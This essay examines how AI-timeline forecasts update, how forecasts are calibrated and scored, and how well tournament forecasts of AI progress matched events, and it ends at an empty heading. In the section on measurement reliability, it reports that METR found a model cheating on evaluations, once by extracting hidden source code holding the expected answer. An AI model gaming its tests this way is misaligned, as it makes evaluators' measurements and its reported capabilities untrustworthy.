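Yudkowsky has complained that other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and wondered whether Metaculus knew what it was doing wrong. Gregory Lewis (2023) replies in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that good forecasts often drift steadily in one direction.

Many forecasting questions are about whether something that could happen at any time, such as the death of a head of state, will happen before a deadline. Each uneventful day leaves less time, so tomorrow's forecast will probably be slightly lower than today's, with a small chance of being much higher. A forecaster who goes straight to zero because they expect this decline will be overconfident.

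Drift can occur without a deadline effect. In January 2022 Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of winning re-election as president of France. If Macron was the favorite, the next piece of news was more likely to be good for him than bad. Lewis supposes that good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. For these to average 60%, good news has to be twice as likely as bad news. Forecasters who expect to learn more should therefore usually expect to become more confident in whatever they already think likely.

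Carlsmith describes one of the exceptions, which he credits to Grace. You are in a boat, 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. You should be 80% confident that you will see no sign and your credence will rise to 10%, even though you expect to survive. Similarly, a person might give AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, made up of an 80% chance that AI investment holds up until 2028 and a 25% chance of AGI by 2035 if it does. They should expect their credence to reach 25% in 2028, while still thinking AGI by 2035 is unlikely.

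Real sluggishness in updating would show up over many questions. Lewis suggests checking whether a forecaster's early forecasts match how often events happen while their later ones become more and more underconfident. Seeing the crowd move toward you is poor evidence that you are the better forecaster. Suppose the crowd correctly gives 90% to each of ten events, and you say 99%. Nine happen, so the crowd moves your way nine times out of ten, yet your average Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090. People who expected AGI early have watched the crowd move toward them for years, but on more or less a single question.

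### Why the median year can slip every year

The rule applies to your credence in a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2036, but not to your median year for AGI. Suppose that at the start of 2027 you think AGI has a 7% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived before. The chance of still having no AGI after t years is 0.93^t, which falls to one half after about 9.6 years, so your median is in 2036. If 2027 passes without AGI and you still put the yearly chance at 7%, your median is again about 9.6 years away, now in 2037. It moves a year later for every year without AGI, and at the start of 2027 you could have predicted the first of these moves with 93% confidence.

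Your credence in AGI by the end of 2036 still follows the rule. It starts at 51.6%. There is a 93% chance that the first year passes without AGI, which would lower it to 48%, and a 7% chance that AGI arrives, which would raise it to 100%. The weighted average is 0.93 × 48% + 0.07 × 100%, or 51.6%. The person in the old joke who always says AGI is ten years away may therefore be consistent.

The median can slip by more than a year for each year that passes if you learn from failures that the problem is hard. Davidson's calendar-year median of 2383, for example, became 2385 after one more year without AGI. Other evidence can move the median earlier. Lewis points out that a forecaster with a lopsided distribution should usually expect new information to move their average toward the most likely outcome, with a smaller chance of a large move toward the tail. For AI timelines, the most likely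 year tends to be earlier than the median.

### The fall in Metaculus's forecast

In the best-known revision, which Ord describes for Forethought, Metaculus's average forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. This moved the expected date about 40 years earlier.

Applying the rule requires turning this into a credence in a fixed event. If the hazard was constant, a median 50 years away means about a 13% chance of AGI within ten years. Five years later, the median was five years away, which means a 50% chance by that same date. Beforehand, a rise from 13% to 50% should have seemed at most about 26% likely, so it was a moderate surprise of the kind that careful forecasters sometimes experience.

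Neither of Lewis's explanations accounts for the rise in the crowd's forecast. A crowd that gave only a 13% chance of AGI within ten years should have expected that figure to fall, both because time was passing and because evidence usually favors the more likely outcome. Since it rose instead, either the crowd saw evidence it had good reason not to expect, or its first estimate was too low given what people already knew.

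Yudkowsky's charge seems to be that the rise was predictable. But a well-informed outsider can sometimes predict how a crowd will move even when the crowd is consistent, just as someone who has seen the X-ray can predict what the patient will soon believe. This would show that the crowd knew less than the outsider, which is a failure of accuracy or effort but not necessarily of logic. Metaculus also combines the forecasts of a changing group of people, so the total can break the rule even if every member follows it.

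### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Individuals are easier to test. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median years for AGI, and the group's next update extends the record to April 2026:

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
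| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 entry is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave in 2018 to human-level AI by 2040. Lifland can't remember exactly why his median moved to 2038 and then to 2035, though he thinks the second change came partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines.

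During 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later. If his hazard rate was constant, the passage of time explains one year of that shift, and evidence has to justify the rest. Some of that evidence was that progress was fast, but not as fast as it might have been. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had seen fairly good arguments that AI might be managing eight-hour programming tasks by that August. Progress on METR's tasks was about 50% faster than its historical rate, but it didn't include the large jump those arguments had suggested was possible.

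Good news about AI can therefore rationally lower a credence in AGI. Suppose you think a jump in AI capabilities has a 20% chance of happening, and you would put the probability of AGI by 2030 at 60% if it happens and 35% if it doesn't. Your credence is now 40%, and there is an 80% chance it will fall to 35%.

In early 2026 the evidence shifted toward shorter timelines. After adding data from new models, the AI Futures Project shortened its estimates of how long time horizons take to double. Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4. One of the new models, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one.

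A reversal like this can look like overreacting to news. One can check by following the forecasts for a single event, AGI before 2028. Kokotajlo gave it about 50% in January 2025, roughly 10% a year later and at least 35% in November 2026, though the last figure assumes no deliberate slowdown. By the 1/x bound, a fall from 50% to 10% followed by a rise to at least 35% should have looked at most about 16% likely at the start. The squared changes come to at least 0.22, and the remaining uncertainty adds about the same amount, so the total is nearly twice the 0.25 expected on average. This is mild evidence of overreaction. Strong evidence would require a similar record on many unrelated questions, and people look at Kokotajlo's record partly because his forecasts have moved so much.

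### November 2026

The latest round of changes began when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

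They then conditioned on the report by keeping only the simulations in which the speedup had reached 1.7. In half of these, a "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrived by February 2027. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. When they also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the remaining simulations had slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

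Under Lifland and colleagues' model, this evidence had a prior probability of 4%, so by Bayes' rule it could multiply a credence by up to 25. But evidence that improbable is also a reason to doubt the model, and they are still looking for what went wrong with it.

Two critics objected to the wider reaction from opposite sides. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that many people were making up for an earlier failure to update, because METR largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported about their own pace. Under the limit on single pieces of evidence, someone who had given METR's confirmation an 80% chance could raise a credence of 20% to at most 25% when it came. Anyone who jumped from 20% to 50% can't have found the companies believable beforehand. Their doubt may have been a mistake or reasonable caution about firms describing their own success.

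In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks that people moved their credences too far. METR studied how much AI is speeding up AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate this research, but doubt that this would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything, since that could require data from many other fields. If METR's findings are equally likely whether or not those people are right, they shouldn't change anyone's credence in the step from automated research to AI that beats experts at everything. Suppose you had given 30% to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and 50% to the second step following in time, which gives 15% for both. Doubling the first number to 60% raises the total to 30%, and raising it further without changing the first number again would take evidence about the second step.

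Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports a change of mind over about three months. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030. The reasons include METR's findings, AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours, and Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Much of this evidence was new, but Patel had also been debating the question with other people, which can reveal what old evidence implies. By contrast, Erdil's median for automating remote work was 2045 before these events, and Patel reports that Erdil's median for "full automation" after them is 2040.

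This doesn't show whether Patel moved too far, too late or by the right amount, because "the better part of a decade" isn't a credence in a fixed event. Suppose Patel's credence in superintelligence by 2030 is now 60%. If the earlier phrase meant 15%, Patel should have given a rise to 60% at most a 1 in 4 chance beforehand. If it meant 30%, the limit is 1 in 2. Patel could have written down two credences in January, one for superintelligence by 2030 if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem that year and one if it didn't. Readers could then have compared the first with Patel's new credence.

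## Calibration and how forecasts are scored

One outcome cannot show whether a credence like Patel's was good, so it takes many forecasts to check probabilities against what happened. A set of forecasts is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster said they would, for example if about 30% of the events given a 30% probability happen.

Judging calibration takes a fairly large set of forecasts. A forecaster who correctly gives ten unrelated events a 70% chance each will see exactly seven of them happen only about 27% of the time. If the events another forecaster puts at 70% really have a 60% chance, it takes more than 80 such questions for that 10-point gap to be twice the typical random error.

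People nevertheless call single forecasts calibrated. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* imagines Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, giving a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. The essay calls this number well calibrated because events the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Here the word describes the team's record, and it applies to the new forecast only if the new question is enough like the old ones. People also call a number calibrated when they mean it seems reasonable given the evidence. Someone who calls a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 calibrated usually means this, since nobody has a record of forecasting the arrival of AGI.

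### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose two people forecast the same ten events, and seven of them happen. Forecaster A gave every event 70%. Forecaster B gave 90% to each of the seven that happened and 20% to each of the three that didn't. A is perfectly calibrated, while B is slightly miscalibrated because all of B's 90% events happened and none of the 20% ones did. But B's forecasts are more useful to anyone who has to act on them, since A's contain no information about which events are more likely.

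The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, reflects this. Lower is better:

A: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21

B: (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.019

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The calculation groups forecasts by their stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events in that group happened, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often the events in each group happened and how often all the events did. It is high when a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. Uncertainty is the share of all the events that happened times the share that didn't, which here is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. It is the same for everyone who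 answers the same questions.

For B, reliability is 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.019, and resolution is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.019 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.019 |

B's resolution is as high as it can be on these questions. To get a perfect score, B would have needed to be certain and forecast 100% and 0%.

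### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect to do best by reporting their real credence. Suppose your credence is p and you report r. You think there is a probability p that the event happens and your penalty is (1 − r)², and a probability 1 − p that it doesn't and your penalty is r². Your expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

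Your report doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second is zero if r equals p and positive otherwise, so you minimize your expected penalty by reporting p. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome rather than its square, someone with a credence of 60% would do best by reporting 100%.

The proof assumes that forecasters want the best expected score. In a contest where only the top scorer wins, a forecaster may do better by taking a gamble. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, by Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, proves that this problem can persist however many questions there are, although it was commonly assumed to fade as the number grows.

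Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, penalizes a forecaster by minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The two rules differ most when a forecaster was nearly certain and wrong:

| Probability given to what happened | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
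| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If AGI arrives by 2030, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a person who gave it 1% from one who gave it 0.1%, while the logarithmic score adds 2.3 to the penalty for every factor of ten. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gave it 0% gets an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score partly for this reason, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The essay argues that such a harsh penalty gives forecasters who are unsure of a small probability a reason to report the top of their range. But someone who thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%, which is also their credence. The essay makes a better objection when it points out that neither score does much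 to expose a forecaster who says 1% about things that happen one time in a million.

### Calibration training

Without training, most people are overconfident. Muehlhauser reports that the statements they make with 90% confidence might be true only 70% of the time. In calibration training, people assign probabilities to statements such as "Napoleon was born on Corsica" and then see whether they were right. After a few hundred statements, a person may find that those they felt 80% sure of were true only 65% of the time, and start saying 65% when they feel that sure.

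Muehlhauser attended a short course run by Hubbard Decision Research, a consulting firm. Two other participants, who seemed new to calibration, were grossly overconfident on the first set of questions and perfectly calibrated on the last, although a single set is a small sample. The firm's founder, Doug Hubbard, says that it has trained well over 1,000 people and that 80% of them reached perfect calibration on trivia within a few hours.

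It is less clear whether calibration training helps with anything besides trivia. In *does calibrated probability assessment training work*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who had looked into some of the evidence objected that people had improved only at the kind of question they had practiced on. This was true even of the best-known practical example, in which the oil company Shell trained its geologists on records of old drilling sites and they reportedly became well calibrated about which new sites would produce oil.

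*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023) reports some evidence that general calibration training transfers to forecasting. In this exploratory study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training, which took less than half an hour, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. Muehlhauser also cites a study by Chang and colleagues in which an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning made the forecasts of randomly chosen contestants in Tetlock's tournaments noticeably more accurate. That training covered more than calibration, including how to use past frequencies.

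But training on general questions has helped only a little with questions about petroleum engineering. Intelligence analysts who were underconfident on one type of task became more underconfident after training. They may have learned to lower their confidence in every answer without getting better at telling when they were right. Someone trained this way might widen the range of dates in their AI timeline, which would improve the forecast only if the range had been too narrow.

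### Open Philanthropy's check of its own forecasts

Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, published the results of Open Philanthropy's practice of attaching forecasts to grants. A typical one gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 forecasts and had scored 743 of them as true or false. In this table, each group includes its upper limit but not its lower one:

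| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Calibration was good except in the last group, where only five of eight forecasts came true. If each of the eight had a 95% chance of coming true, three or more would fail about 1 time in 170. This is some evidence of overconfidence, but weaker than it looks, because any of the ten groups could have come out badly by chance.

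The average Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than the 0.25 the staff would have got by saying 50% every time. Resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. With uncertainty at about 0.25, Murphy's formula puts miscalibration at only about 0.004, so the staff resembled forecaster A much more than forecaster B. Prieto reports Muehlhauser's guess that this is because people can become calibrated by learning the limits of their own knowledge, but resolution requires research into each question, and staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

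The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, and could have decided unclear cases in their own favor. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring and may have differed from those that were scored. Longer-range forecasts were as accurate as the others, but Prieto suspects that staff chose easier questions when looking further ahead, and only 13% of the forecasts looked four years ahead or more. GiveWell (2024), a charity evaluator, reviewed its own forecasts and found that its staff and the organizations they work with were often too optimistic about how soon things would get done.

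### One milestone, one outcome

A forecaster can give separate probabilities for AGI by 2030, by 2035 and by 2040, but these are not three independent tests. If AGI arrives in 2029, all three events happen, and if it arrives in 2060, none of them do. A scoring rule can evaluate a whole distribution against a single outcome. The continuous ranked probability score, for example, in effect adds up the Brier scores for the cumulative probability at every date. But a person who puts all their probability on 2031 for no good reason will still outscore every careful forecaster if AGI arrives that year.

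Asking about many AI milestones is less useful for testing calibration than it seems, because the outcomes tend to be correlated. Suppose you give 30% to each of 20 AI milestones for 2028. If they were independent, you would expect about six to happen, and usually between four and eight. Now suppose they all depend on whether AI progress speeds up, which you think is 50% likely, and that each has a 55% chance if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Your 30% is still right for each milestone, but about 11 will happen if progress speeds up and about one if it doesn't, so you will look badly miscalibrated either way.

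The long wait also gives forecasters a reason to name early dates. Many forecasting sites award points as soon as an event happens, but if it doesn't happen, forecasters have to wait until the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, proved that proper scoring rules stop rewarding honesty under this arrangement if forecasters prefer earlier rewards. Suppose your credence in AGI by 2040 is 50%, and you care twice as much about a score you receive when AGI arrives as about one you receive in 2040. You then minimize

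0.5 × 2 × (1 − r)² + 0.5 × r²

and the best report is about 67%.

Hoga and Lehmann studied 202 active Metaculus users to see whether real forecasters do this. They compared questions that could only be settled on a fixed date, such as who would control the US Senate after an election, with questions about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. When users said 25%, fixed-date events happened 23% of the time and the others 17%. The difference remained when they compared each user only with themselves and adjusted for question topic. Most of the forecasts covered less than a year, and Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to be worse over longer periods.

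The users may simply have overestimated how often sudden events happen. Hoga and Lehmann think this unlikely, because forecasts were too low when a question asked whether an event would *not* happen. But someone who overestimated sudden events would make that error too. Either explanation gives reason to suspect that Metaculus's AGI forecasts are too early. Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to ask whether the event will happen by a fixed date and to give no reward until then. But nobody can postpone informal rewards such as fame, which a commentator who correctly predicts that AGI will come soon will receive long before one who correctly predicts that it will come late.

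### Using nearer questions instead

One substitute is to score forecasters on AI questions that will have answers within a few years. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of such questions from Metaculus. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), the set had 111 questions, with horizons of six months to more than six years, and 69 had answers by June 2023.

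Near-term questions test a timeline only if their answers bear on it. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, includes instructions for an AI model to write near-term questions about distant outcomes. The answer to an ideal question would reduce two people's disagreement about the distant outcome. Such questions are hard to find for AI timelines, because two people can agree about every benchmark result until 2030 and still disagree about whether AI will automate research in the 2040s.

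A good record on near-term questions may also be weak evidence of accuracy on distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions resolved from its 2022 tournament with their views about existential risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. More accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower risk estimates, so their accuracy could not settle the disagreement about long-term risk. The same may be true of disagreements about AI timelines.

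### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasts can also be scored without an outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two groups that can't communicate, and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. They hoped that forecasters would expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, and would therefore do the same.

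But people can also match each other's answers without working hard. Karger and colleagues imagine asking three people how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and paying them only if all three agree. A lazy answer is 0, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modeling gives 500 million. If all three say 0, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone, and the same is true if they all say 500 million. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one person always works hard, that the others know this, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume that anyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer.

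For AI timelines, the last assumption is doubtful. Kokotajlo and Erdil have both worked hard on the question and still disagree. If your credence in AGI by 2040 is 60% but you expect the other group's median to be 30%, you will earn the most by answering 30%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have no reason to expect bias from one another, but nobody has a strong record on AGI. Karger and colleagues also recommend large teams, so that nobody holds back a fact for fear that the other side has missed it. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that anyone might come across, but not with an unusual judgment about what the facts mean.

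Published forecasts make it even easier to match other people's predictions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that once a tournament has published its medians, the next group of forecasters can try to match those numbers instead of predicting the truth. Anyone asked to predict other people's AI timelines can already look up the forecasts on Metaculus.

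The method did well in its main experiment. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. Karger and colleagues told one group that they would score its forecasts against the outcomes, another that they would compare its forecasts with those of superforecasters, and a third that accuracy would not affect its pay. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. When the measure covered the whole range of each forecast, the first group did slightly better than the second. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that participants were trying to match people they probably considered better forecasters than themselves, which gives a stronger reason for honesty than trying to match equals.

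In a second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. Although the teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, their forecasts of the number of deaths were too low. In August 2020, their combined median forecasts were 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021 alone. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

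Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answers, and found the evidence for them limited and generally weak. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues on a related method, people who played a simple game repeatedly soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, while those paid a flat fee were more truthful.

Forecasters can also be tested on how well they predict other people's forecasts. According to *the forecasting proficiency test*, this identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them on outcomes. The 2022 tournament asked participants to predict each other's answers, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the results to argue about human extinction by 2100. Among superforecasters, the fifth who best predicted others' forecasts gave extinction a 0.4% chance, while the worst fifth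 gave it 7%. The paper suggests that the first group best understood their opponents' arguments. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, and most superforecasters gave low probabilities, so someone with a low estimate could predict other superforecasters well without understanding anyone who disagreed. A fairer test would score people only on how well they predict a group whose views differ from their own.

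## How well AI forecasts have matched events

The largest set of AI predictions old enough to compare with events comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they made their last changes by October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

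By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Institute graded the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

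| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% probability and the experts 24.6%. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, so these four may be more surprising than a typical set.

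### How far the AI results favor the experts

If each group's forecasts represent an outlook on how fast AI would improve, then by Bayes' rule the Olympiad result multiplies the odds in favor of the experts' outlook by 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. A reader who had thought the two outlooks equally likely to be right should now be about 79% confident in the experts' outlook.

The rapid improvement of large language models probably lay behind all four results. Someone who had learned in 2024 that AI was far ahead of the forecasts on MATH would have raised their probability of Olympiad gold before the contest took place. Multiplying the ratios in the last column treats each result as a separate surprise, so it probably overstates the evidence. The product is about 65, which would take the same reader from 50% to more than 98%.

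If both groups had thought AI could not win gold without also doing this well on the other three tests, their probability for all four results together would equal their probability for gold. That was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, so the ratio would again be 3.7. Separate probabilities for each test don't show how closely the forecasters expected the results to go together. If both groups saw a strong link, the right ratio is much nearer to 4 than to 65.

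Forecasters who give low probabilities also tend to gain a little when they are right and lose a lot when they are wrong. If AI had not won gold, the odds would have moved toward the superforecasters by a factor of only 97.7/91.4, or 1.07. The same is true of a question that closes in 2030, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, so it would take about 26 independent results like that no to cancel out one yes.

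### The rest of the tournament

Across all 38 questions, the experts did no better than the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The experts' advantage on AI disappears partly because of climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tons that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which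 made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The Olympiad result therefore doesn't justify always trusting the people who expect more from a technology.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The Institute says the questions suited such rules, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Questions about AI suit them less well, because the quantities change quickly and the trend itself can speed up.

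### Task lengths in 2026

By the spring of 2026, AI had exceeded forecasters' expectations several times. In the eighth LEAP wave (April 20 to May 11), the Institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year.

The 80% threshold matters because METR's time horizons for 80% success are much shorter than the 50% horizons described earlier. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread.

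When the LEAP wave opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. With more than seven months left in the year, AI had passed the public's median forecast and made about five sixths of the gain the median expert expected.

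Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December is a doubling about every seven months. At the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo had adopted that spring, the December figure would have been 6.4 hours.

The experts' answers also imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would manage tasks of 8 hours or more with 80% success in 2030 or earlier. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings, so if AI gets there some time in 2030, each doubling takes about three years instead of seven months. These medians come from different questions, and it's possible that no single expert held both views. But people who extend a trend for eight months and then mostly abandon it should have a reason to think it will break. The median superforecaster expected 8-hour tasks by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The experts were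 therefore more cautious than the superforecasters, whereas in 2022 the superforecasters had been more cautious about AI.

METR's latest results don't settle the question about December. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Those are 50% horizons, so comparing them directly with LEAP's 3.4 hours would greatly overstate the forecasters' error. If the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon were the same as for GPT-5, about 5.5 to 1, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. That would be well above all three medians, but it is only a rough guess because the ratio varies between models and METR has changed the tasks.

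### How firm the measurements are

Whether a forecast of 3.4 hours turns out to be right can depend on how METR analyzes its data. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though it could not rule out any increase from 0% to 50%. A 20% increase would raise the May result from 3 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 43 minutes, above every group's median forecast for December.

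Cheating by newer models has also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

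The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasts would therefore be tested more fairly if they predicted how many times the horizon will double as well as how many hours it will reach.

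Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone extending the trend from the easier stretch should have expected slower growth afterwards. Yet the 80% horizon rose from GPT-5's 25 minutes to over 3 hours in about nine months, faster than its long-run average.

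Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for a surprise. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about 5 hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a middle 60% range of about 15 to 40. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her January median. Her revision may still prove reasonable, because the new tasks differ from the old ones and she had doubted that METR could measure such long horizons. But on the evidence so far, she was better calibrated in January than in March. Her January median for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines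 dozens of benchmarks into one score, was 169 by the end of the year, up from 154. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives a score of 166 for a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

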